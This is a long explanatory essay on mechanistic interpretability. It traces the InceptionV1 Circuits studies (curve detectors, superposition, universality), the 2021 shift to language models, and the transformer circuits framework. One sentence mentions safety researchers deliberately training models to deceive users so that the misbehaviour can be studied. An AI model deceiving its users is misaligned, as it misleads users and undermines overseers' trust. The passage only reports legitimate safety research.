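# Studying One Neural Network in Depth: From InceptionV1 to Language Models

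## What does it mean to study one network in depth?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its numbers come from training on examples rather than from a programmer, so at first nobody knows what any given part does. Around 2020, most interpretability work aimed for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. In the single-model strategy, many researchers instead study one fixed, trained network in great detail, so that their findings and tools accumulate.

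The best-known early subject of this kind of study was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014 under the name GoogLeNet and that won that year's ImageNet contest in recognising photographs. From March 2020 into 2021, members of OpenAI's Clarity team and outside collaborators published the Circuits thread, a series of short articles about InceptionV1, in Distill, an online machine learning journal. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which the thread's introduction described as a lot, but within reach of a group effort. The proposal was to go through the model "neuron by neuron" and try to understand each one and its connections.

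### Neurons, weights and circuits in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 takes in the pixels of a photograph and puts out a score for each of a thousand categories, about a hundred of them kinds of dog. In between lie layers of neurons. A neuron in this sense is only a small sum. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result if that is positive, or zero if it is not:

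a = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the activations of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A neuron fires when a is above zero. An earlier neuron excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative.

The network is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A 5 by 5 grid of weights might connect one neuron to another, and sliding that grid across the image produces a map of where the later neuron's pattern occurs. Each neuron is counted once in the total of 10,000, even though it is applied at many positions. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final classification and doesn't directly reward neurons for detecting any particular pattern.

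Two more terms come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The network sometimes represents a feature with a single neuron and sometimes with a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation.

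Researchers who study the same network can build on each other's work. Chris Olah (2020), in the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compared the task to reading a computer program without knowing what its variables stand for. The weights of the first layer are easy to interpret because they attach to pixels. A weight deeper in the network connects two neurons, and no one can interpret it without knowing what both respond to. Each neuron that one researcher explains therefore helps the others interpret some of the weights. These explanations don't automatically carry over to a different network, where the neuron with the same number will usually do something else.

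By Olah's count in 2020, the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. The thread's chat channel had more than 300 members, but only about 20 were active. Olah also set a challenge to fully understand one non-trivial neural network. No human understood any such network, he said, and showing that someone could, even with immense effort, would change the debate. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate because so much work had already gone into it.

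### The curve detectors

The group's most thorough study examined ten neurons in mixed3b (or 3b), the fifth layer from the input. Each responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose these neurons for tactical reasons. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors (Gabor filters), but many researchers doubted that later neurons track anything a person could put into words. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge and is easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for a researcher to follow every connection back to the pixels.

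Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves, and meant the list to be used for testing claims about any feature. Several of the methods have long been used in visual neuroscience.

Feature visualization starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the chosen neuron fire more strongly. For these neurons the result is always a curve, even when the researchers add a term that favors varied images. This is causal evidence, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. But it only covers the neuron's strongest activations, and a neuron could behave quite differently when it fires weakly.

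The second check therefore uses ordinary photographs. For one neuron, 3b:379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. The neuron fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, mostly weakly. Strong firing very reliably coincided with curves, but many of the patches that made the neuron fire weakly were labelled "unrelated". When *Curve Detectors* weights each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output.

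The article attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. Visualizations of what had excited the neuron give this some support, since they showed subtle curves in many patches where Cammarata had seen none. But those visualizations are made from the same network's activations and weights, so they cannot independently confirm that a curve was there. This seems the weakest of the seven kinds of evidence, and it comes from only one neuron and one labeller.

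For cleaner stimuli, the researchers rendered artificial curves of every orientation and a range of radii. The best of these raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines activated the neuron only partially, in a narrow band of orientations, and angles activated it more as the researchers rounded them. The experiment also exposed a weakness, in that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations.

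The fourth check, joint tuning, examines the ten neurons as a family. The researchers took photographs that excite one curve detector and rotated them. As one neuron stopped firing, the next began, and so on around the circle of orientations. The coverage is not quite even, with two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps. Gorton later found more curve features there, reported in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the whole family as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation.

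### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The other three kinds of evidence concern the circuit. One is that a method for detecting curves can be read from the weights. The layer before 3b contains simpler, early curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of these to each full detector. When the two respond to similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along an arc that matches the curve the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore fires when the early detector responds to pieces of matching curve all along that arc. When the two respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the later neuron.

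The earlier layers, back to the input, are assembled in the same way. Edge detectors combine into short, rough lines, these combine into longer lines and early curves, and lines and early curves combine into the detectors in 3b. The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the neuron, a symmetry called equivariance in the thread. Rohin Shah, who summarised the thread for the Alignment Newsletter, estimated that this symmetry cuts the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, because one explanation covers all the rotated copies.

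The picture is simplified, because the 5 by 5 grids are the product of two successive sets of weights and the analysis ignores the step between them, which sets negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues also did not know what the many smaller weights do, although they saw no sign in them of a second cause of firing.

The next kind of evidence is how the network uses the curve detectors. The later-layer features that draw on them involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and the weights combine the curves as one would expect.

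The last and most demanding test is whether the researchers understand the algorithm well enough to write it themselves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. According to the Alignment Newsletter, one of the team set the weights for a circuit of around 50,000 parameters without looking at the originals. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The team then compared the activations of the hand-written and natural detectors on the same synthetic curves. The hand-written detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

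In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2024) concludes that the team had taken this part of InceptionV1 apart correctly. That is fair for the main algorithm, since a wrong account of it would be unlikely to have produced working curve detectors. But the comparison between the hand-written version and the original used drawn curves, and Shah noted that the hand-written version lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture, so the reconstruction left out whatever provides that robustness.

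Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works mainly on language models, described a stricter test in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems. He wrote that the team had put the hand-coded neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. Nanda gave no figure, and the same list includes the open question of how much of the performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover.

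The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family, but *Curve Detectors* reports that they spent months on it. At that rate, nobody would finish studying 10,000 neurons. Their answer was that the basics of a family are usually clear at first glance from a feature visualization and a few photographs, and that the months of work produced further detail and a set of reusable techniques. Very few of the 3,000 neurons described as understood "quite well" were studied nearly as closely as the curve detectors.

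Deeper circuits turned out to be readable, at least in places. InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways for dog heads that run through several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah reported that when researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from a circuit of this kind, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Experiments like this can show that a description of a circuit is wrong, which is much of what Olah and colleagues had in mind when they proposed treating interpretability as a natural science.

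### Neurons with more than one meaning

Studying a network neuron by neuron works best when each neuron has one meaning, but many neurons have several. The standard example is 4e:55, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization suggests that it responds to these separately rather than to some subtle quality cats and cars share, because the images that excite it contain distinct whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic.

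Reading algorithms from a network's weights doesn't work when the neurons are polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which no one can consider separately.

A circuit for cars gave a clue to where such neurons come from. The layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars and little else, using windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a neuron for cars. *Zoom In* called this superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Sharing does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because later layers can still tell them apart. It also helps that a high-dimensional space has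 room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The car circuit suggests that the mixing isn't a side effect of cars and dogs being related concepts, because the network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs.

In 2020, the researchers studying InceptionV1 hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks that never mix features, but they had no method for doing either.

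### Why universality matters

*Zoom In* gathered all this into three claims, which it presented as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The paper modeled this approach on Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

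The curve detectors are good evidence for the claims about features and circuits, at least in early layers. They don't support universality, because ten neurons in one network cannot show what other networks contain. Hardly anyone needs to know how a classifier from 2014 finds curves, so the value of the months of work depends on whether InceptionV1 can stand in for other networks.

Biologists call such a stand-in a model organism. It is a species, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, that they study intensively because much of what they find also holds in related species. InceptionV1 is a model organism in this sense. AI safety researchers later gave the term another meaning, a model that they deliberately train to misbehave, for instance to deceive its users, so that they can examine the misbehaviour under controlled conditions. This second meaning does not apply to InceptionV1,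 because Google trained it to classify photographs and the Circuits researchers studied it as they found it.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of visual features. Studying one network would then teach them about all the others. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year". Similarly, if every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on cells in general and study only the few species that mattered to them. Circuits research would survive, but studying a single model in depth would lose most of its point, since researchers would have to start again with each new model. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases,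 in which some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others afresh.

*Zoom In* describes its evidence as "anecdotal". It reports that a couple of low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, recur in several vision networks. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side of its field and smooth texture on the other, and seems to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Like curve detectors, these neurons form a family that covers the full circle of orientations, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes. *Zoom In* shows examples of both features from InceptionV1 and three other well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reports such features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

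This evidence is suggestive but narrow. The networks are all convolutional and learned from natural photographs, and the two features sit in early layers, where networks can differ least. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later reported a similar curve circuit in a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. But according to Olah's slides, networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn features with a recognisable meaning.

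Earlier researchers had found that neurons in separately trained networks often correlate strongly, but correlated neurons can still detect different features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies, for example, will fire on many of the same images. A proper test of universality would first characterise several features as closely as the curve detectors and show that those same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. It would then look for the same structure of weights between them in each model. "Zoom In" suggests that universality is likely true, but says that too little work had gone into such comparisons to give a confident answer.

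## Why did this work on vision models largely stop after 2021?

The Circuits thread ended without that test of universality. Its ninth and last article appeared in April 2021, and by December Chris Olah, who had led the group, was publishing on language models at a different company. Although this research programme stopped, other researchers kept interpreting vision models, and a few later returned to InceptionV1.

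### From the last Circuits articles to the first transformer paper

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left with some colleagues to help start Anthropic, an AI company focused on the safety of large models. The OpenAI team's work kept appearing for another four months. *Visualizing Weights*, an article on ways to display a network's weights, came out on 4 February 2021. A paper on CLIP, a newer OpenAI model, followed on 4 March, and the last Circuits article, on a pattern called weight banding, on 8 April. Olah was an author of the March and April papers, but he did the CLIP work while still at OpenAI, and he is credited only with helping to edit the April article.

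OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, whereas InceptionV1 sorts images into fixed categories. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP's later layers that respond to a subject in almost any form. Olah discussed them with Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). One neuron fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of his written name. Another fires for the colour yellow and for the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that respond in this way to Halle Berry or Jennifer Aniston. About 5% of CLIP's last layer concerned geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed.

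The vision work was still producing new findings in its last months. Once the team knew that CLIP could read, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested that written words might fool it, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they did. When someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Olah valued this kind of result because interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves, and correctly predicting a model's behaviour offers some protection against that. CLIP's early layers also contained many of the features that the team knew from other vision models, which he counted as further evidence for universality.

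*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) studied a pattern that covers a whole layer. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and some other classifiers, the weights form horizontal stripes so regular that Ludwig Schubert, who found them, took them for a bug. After this layer, the networks average each neuron's activation over all positions in the image, which discards information about where things are. The researchers suspected that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position. When they trained a simplified network on photographs turned by 90 degrees, the stripes turned too, and when they removed the averaging step, the stripes disappeared. Both results held when they retrained InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 still had stripes without the averaging.

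Distill announced its hiatus on 2 July 2021. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in August, Olah said he had switched to language models "very recently" and had only preliminary results. He may have said this in the spring, because the producer combined several recording sessions, one of them a couple of weeks after the CLIP paper. On 22 December, Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), its first paper on circuits in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

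### Who moved and who stayed

Olah's departure fits these dates well and is probably a large part of the answer, but most of the group did not go with him. Distill credits nine people as participants in the Circuits thread, and Olah is the only one of them among the 25 people credited on Anthropic's December paper. A March 2021 paper by Goh and colleagues still listed Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss and Michael Petrov at OpenAI. Shan Carter had gone to Observable, a data visualisation company.

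The four who remained had written much of the thread and built many of its tools, yet the thread gained no articles after April. OpenAI's later circuits research was also on language models. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, which makes them easier for a person to follow. Nobody from the 2020 team was an author of the paper.

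The published credits suggest why Olah's departure could matter so much. He helped frame the CLIP paper's argument, mentored every member of the team and contributed to much of the text, and he had done similar work on *Zoom In*. The project could easily have lapsed when he left, without anyone deciding to end it. This doesn't explain why Olah himself stopped working on vision models, since he could have continued with InceptionV1 at Anthropic.

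### The loss of the journal

Distill's hiatus was probably not a second cause, even though the thread had no other home. The last Circuits article came out almost three months before the hiatus was announced. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill's editors, 2021) also allowed existing threads to add articles and did not affect papers already under review. Olah and Cammarata, the thread's main authors, were two of the four people who drafted the notice, so they knew they could continue.

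Distill's editors gave two main reasons for stopping. They no longer believed that a journal was the best way to support interactive articles, and they were burnt out. All of them were volunteers, and they had spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, helping the authors with diagrams and writing. They also found it awkward to publish their own work. Critics saw editors' articles as self-promotion, and Distill had rejected some of these articles for that reason, even though the editors thought they were valuable. The editors advised authors to publish on their own websites, using Distill's free template.

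With Distill on hiatus, Anthropic's researchers published their work on their own website, Transformer Circuits Thread, where they explained that they would previously have submitted it to the journal. Anyone who wanted to continue with InceptionV1 could have done the same, so the hiatus didn't make research on vision models harder to publish than research on language models. It may still have had some effect, because an article with this much visual material takes a great deal of work and the people who knew how to make one were tired.

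### The case for large models

Anthropic's founders deliberately chose to focus on language models. Dario Amodei, a co-founder, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that they made interpretability central to the new company and, "crucially", focused it on large language models. He was writing four years later, in an essay on the dangers of deploying powerful AI that nobody understands, and his history is slightly simpler than the one in documents from the time. He ends the vision era in 2020, before the CLIP paper, and presents superposition as something Anthropic encountered in language models, although Olah and colleagues had already used the word for InceptionV1's car circuit. But his account of the choice of language agrees with the earlier evidence, since Elhage and colleagues opened their 2021 paper with the growing real-world use of language models such as GPT-3.

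The fullest explanation from the time is in Wiblin's interview, where Olah gave three arguments for doing safety research on the largest models. The main one was that companies will keep building larger models almost whatever happens, and that large models differ in kind from small ones. Olah's example was that some of the largest language models answer a question wrongly in one context but correctly when the question is worded differently, so in some sense they had the answer all along. Researchers can't study this in small models because small models struggle to produce anything coherent.

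If both premises are true, safety researchers can either study models that other people have trained or work inside an organisation that trains its own. Olah estimated that studying other people's models leaves them one to three years behind. Academic laboratories would be furthest behind, because many have only a few processors and no experience with large models. He expected a delay of six months to a year even for safety researchers at a company that trains large models, if they did not work closely with the people doing the training.

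Olah's second argument addressed people who think deep learning may be too dangerous to continue. They would want a drastic measure, such as a moratorium on models above a certain size. Olah thought governments and companies would agree to this only if they saw compelling evidence of danger, and that researchers could get such evidence only from large models. His third argument was that safe AI could do a great deal to reduce poverty, disease and other existing harms, and that losing those benefits would also be a grave failure.

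Wiblin objected that a new company training large models might speed up the development it was worried about. Olah sympathized strongly, and was especially concerned that a race would lead companies to cut corners on safety. But he replied that one more company would add little to a strong trend, and that it could limit the harm by being careful about how it advertised its models and whether it trained the largest ones. He also thought that a given amount of safety research might achieve far more on large models, which he illustrated with a ratio of 20 to 1 that he had not measured.

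Much of the argument depends on that ratio, and Olah had only a few examples to support it. He was also a founder of the company and was hiring for it. But he said this at about the time he changed subjects, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything written later.

The argument is about model size, though, and one of Olah's examples was the study of CLIP, which is mainly a vision model. He said the team could not have done that study without access to a state-of-the-art model. The argument therefore led to language only because the largest models of 2021, with hundreds of billions of parameters, were language models. It also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's first work, which analysed very small transformers.

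Olah also had a scientific reason. Several listeners had asked whether the circuits approach would work on language, and he thought doubt was reasonable until someone showed that it would. Many researchers were already interpreting language models, but most started from a known linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun, and checked whether they could predict it from the network's activations. Olah preferred to start from the network's parts and work out what they do, and he didn't think anyone had yet explained a language model's mechanisms that way. In the interview he called himself an amateur at this, but said that he and his colleagues had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits and that it "seems quite easy".

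### Obstacles and unfinished work

Another possibility is that the researchers left vision because they were stuck. *Zoom In* had called polysemantic neurons a major challenge, and a year later nobody had a way to separate their meanings. The largest circuit the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, and Petrov and colleagues wrote that one of the major limitations of circuits "has been how small-scale it is". This limitation made weight banding more appealing, because researchers can see that pattern without examining each neuron in turn.

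Both problems were worse in language models. The largest had millions of times as many parameters as that circuit, and their neurons were harder to interpret. Amodei writes that Anthropic soon found some neurons with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts.

Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave two reasons why transformers have much more superposition than vision models. The first is that features of language are rarer. A single photograph contains many vertical edges, but Olah guessed that his own name might come up once in a hundred million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Rare features seldom occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference. The second is that language has far more features worth representing. An image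 classifier soon runs out of features that would improve its answers much, but a language model has many more to represent, each nearly as useful as the last.

However, Olah does not appear to have known all this when he made the move. In 2021 he told Wiblin that features often seem to become "crisper" and less entangled as models improve, perhaps because weak models lack the capacity to form the right concepts. He cited work by Jacob Hilton in which features became easier to interpret as the training data became more varied. He didn't know whether polysemantic neurons would disappear in very large models. Scale was the problem that frightened him most, and he put his confidence in overcoming it above 50%. Two years later he was "very worried" about superposition but more optimistic about scale.

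So he may have hoped that larger models would be cleaner, which could have made language models more attractive. But he also described the gap in scale between his circuits and language models as the main weakness of his approach, and that would be a poor reason to move to them. The obstacles applied to both vision and language models, and they were a reason to look for new methods.

The explanation with the least support is that researchers had nothing left to learn from InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. They also left announced work undone. Distill described *Curve Detectors* as the first of three articles on that family of neurons, but the thread has only two. *Zoom In* announced a detailed study of the dog-head circuit, in which the team would test its account by editing the weights. No such article appeared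 in the thread, though the thread's page still says to expect more.

The work therefore most likely largely stopped because Olah left OpenAI, he and Anthropic's other founders chose to study language models because those were the largest and most consequential, and nobody who stayed at OpenAI continued it. The evidence is strongest for why the founders chose language models, because Olah gave his reasons at the time. It is much less certain why those who stayed didn't continue the work.

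The move also made the single-model strategy harder to carry out. Olah told Wiblin that OpenAI had built a public website called Microscope where anyone could look up any neuron in InceptionV1. By 2023 Anthropic had a similar tool for language models, called Lexiscope, but Olah described it as internal. In 2021 he had suggested that a few organisations might train large models and many people might study them, but he was unsure how those organisations could safely give everyone access. Researchers outside Anthropic who wanted to study a language model together would have to find one that was open to all of them.

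## What had to change before a transformer could be studied this way?

Researchers could read parts of InceptionV1 because each weight connects two neurons and many of those neurons have a recognisable meaning. A transformer also has neurons, but it has attention heads too, which have no counterpart in a convolutional network, and its layers pass information along differently. In a December 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models. They developed a new way to write down what a transformer computes, and they trained a series of very small networks instead of studying one existing network.

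### How a transformer works

A language model like GPT-3 reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At every position, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the prediction at any position depends only on the token there and the ones before it.

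The first step, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, and every position in the text has its own. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at each position into logits. In a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, the steps are:

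x₀ = W_E t

x₁ = x₀ + the outputs of all the attention heads

x₂ = x₁ + the output of the MLP layer

logits = W_U x₂

Here t is the token, W_E is the embedding matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Larger models repeat the two middle steps many times.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It then brings over information from those positions in proportion to their weights. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of a model predicting the number at the start of a new line in a numbered list. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the 5 at the start of the previous line, because getting from 5 to 6 is easy.

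An MLP layer contains ordinary neurons, much like those of InceptionV1, and works on each position separately. Nanda said that heads move information between positions and MLP layers process it. He used the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" as an example. He predicted that heads would first gather the fragments "E", "iff" and "el" at the position of "Tower". Neurons there would respond to the combination by adding the information that the tower is in Paris, and later heads would carry that information to the final "of". There was suggestive evidence for the overall route, but the neurons' role was his guess.

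In InceptionV1, every number that passes between layers is the activation of a neuron, and the rule that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately. This encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. Nothing acts separately on each number in a transformer's residual stream. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so a researcher could rotate the whole space, rotate those matrices to match, and the model would behave identically. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no privileged basis. Asking what its 300th number detects is not very useful, because a rotation would change the answer without changing what the model does.

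The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" therefore avoids interpreting the stream itself. Instead, it multiplies the matrix an earlier layer writes with by the matrix a later layer reads with. The products, which it calls virtual weights, show how much the later layer picks up from the earlier one, however many layers lie between them.

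### Models trained to be studied

The paper's models have zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. Most have 12 heads in each layer, and they can process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Nelson Elhage made them for the paper. The authors also left biases (the constants that a layer adds) and a rescaling step called layer normalisation out of the analysis. They considered these omissions superficial because most of what was left out can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

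"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes removing the MLP layers as "a very substantive change" and gives two reasons for it. Attention heads raised problems that the vision work had never faced, and these were easier to treat in isolation. The researchers had also had much less success understanding MLP layers.

The researchers in the Circuits thread took InceptionV1 as they found it, whereas Elhage and colleagues chose a design that they could analyse. They went from zero layers to one and then to two to see what each extra layer makes possible, which no single fixed network can show. The disadvantage is that a two-layer transformer without MLP layers has no practical use, while InceptionV1 was a working classifier. The small models are interesting only if some of what researchers learn from them carries over to larger ones.

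The paper's order differs somewhat from the order of discovery. The authors had been trying to understand language models for about a year, and they acknowledge that experiments on large models informed their framework. They say they studied the small models mainly to illustrate and support a theory they already had. This makes the theory's fit to the small models less impressive, but it also makes the theory somewhat more likely to be relevant to large ones.

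### No layers: a table of word pairs

A transformer with no layers embeds each token and immediately unembeds it:

logits = W_U W_E t

No information moves between positions, so the model can only predict the next token from the current one. At best, it can learn how often one token follows another (bigram statistics). Quanta Magazine (2022) gave the example of a model that memorises "grass" as the most common word after "green".

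The same product of matrices appears in every larger transformer, because a token's embedding always has a direct path through the residual stream to the unembedding. There, this path tends to represent word pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### The two halves of an attention head

In the usual description, an attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the vector at each available position by W_K to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher the attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head also multiplies each vector by W_V to get a value, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the result by W_O before adding it to the residual stream.

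Elhage and colleagues rearranged these steps without changing the result. Programmers usually stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix, because computers do this efficiently. But the calculation is equivalent to letting each head work independently and adding up their outputs. Within a head, the four matrices matter only as two products:

attention score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

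information moved = W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Here i is the current position and j is the position the head might attend to. The first product determines where the head attends, and the second determines what it copies from there. McCormick (2025), who explains transformer mathematics in a series of tutorials, thought the novelty was in recognising that the output matrix belongs with the values. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claimed little mathematical novelty and described its contribution as using such observations to reverse engineer models.

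In a one-layer model, x is the embedding of a token, so both products can be extended to begin and end at tokens. The query-key circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the attention score for one pair of tokens. The output-value circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, is a table of the same size, listing how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every next token.

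These tables are easier to read than the deeper weights of InceptionV1 because each entry relates two tokens, whose meanings are known from the start.

The query-key circuit also differs in kind from anything in the curve detectors. Those neurons only take weighted sums of their inputs, whereas an attention score multiplies two parts of the input, the current token and the earlier one, which makes it a bilinear function. The closest precedent in the earlier work was in CLIP, where Goh and colleagues studied how the image and text halves of the model interact.

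### From a product to a sum of paths

The authors' main technique, path expansion, uses the ordinary rule for multiplying out brackets. A one-layer model is a product of the embedding, the attention layer and the unembedding. The attention layer is itself a sum, because it passes on the residual stream unchanged and adds the output of each head. Multiplying out gives, for position i:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

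The first term is the direct path. Each head h adds another term, in which Aʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives to position j when it computes the output at position i. A model with 12 heads therefore has 13 paths from input to output. Researchers can study each path separately because the logits are the sum of the paths' contributions.

The model isn't strictly linear, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" deals with this through a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records all the attention weights. The second run holds those weights fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The query-key circuits explain the recorded weights, and the output-value circuits explain everything that follows from them.

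Path expansion would not be exact on InceptionV1, where every layer sets negative values to zero before passing them on. The curve study had to ignore that step, which an attention-only transformer doesn't have. Because the residual stream is linear, the researchers could no longer examine its numbers one by one, but they could trace paths through it exactly.

### One layer: skip-trigrams

The head terms involve three tokens. A head moves information from an earlier source token to the current token, which changes the probability of a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues called this pattern a skip-trigram, because any number of other tokens may come between the first two. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the probability of "mind". In another skip-trigram, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the probability of "nes", which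 makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy. When an earlier token could plausibly come next, they attend to it and raise its probability. Some can copy a word even when it is split into tokens differently the second time. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. These heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

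"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the eigenvalues of each head's output-value circuit to count copying heads without reading billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue corresponds, roughly, to a group of tokens that raise one another's probability. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a large majority of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy to a significant degree, which agreed with direct inspection of the tables. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own probability.

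The tables also revealed mistakes. Suppose a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". How strongly the head attends to "keep" depends on both "keep" and the current token, "in" or "at", but what it then predicts depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Researchers found many errors of this kind, although they didn't measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions. They could explain these errors by looking inside the network, as they could when a written note fooled CLIP.

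With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table for a one-layer model has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of such a model to that of someone who knows how to query a large database, because nothing about the algorithm remains mysterious but there is too much to hold in one's head. With a small vocabulary, this difficulty disappears. In *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a one-layer model has to pick out the highest whole number in its input, and the complete tables are small enough to display as pictures.

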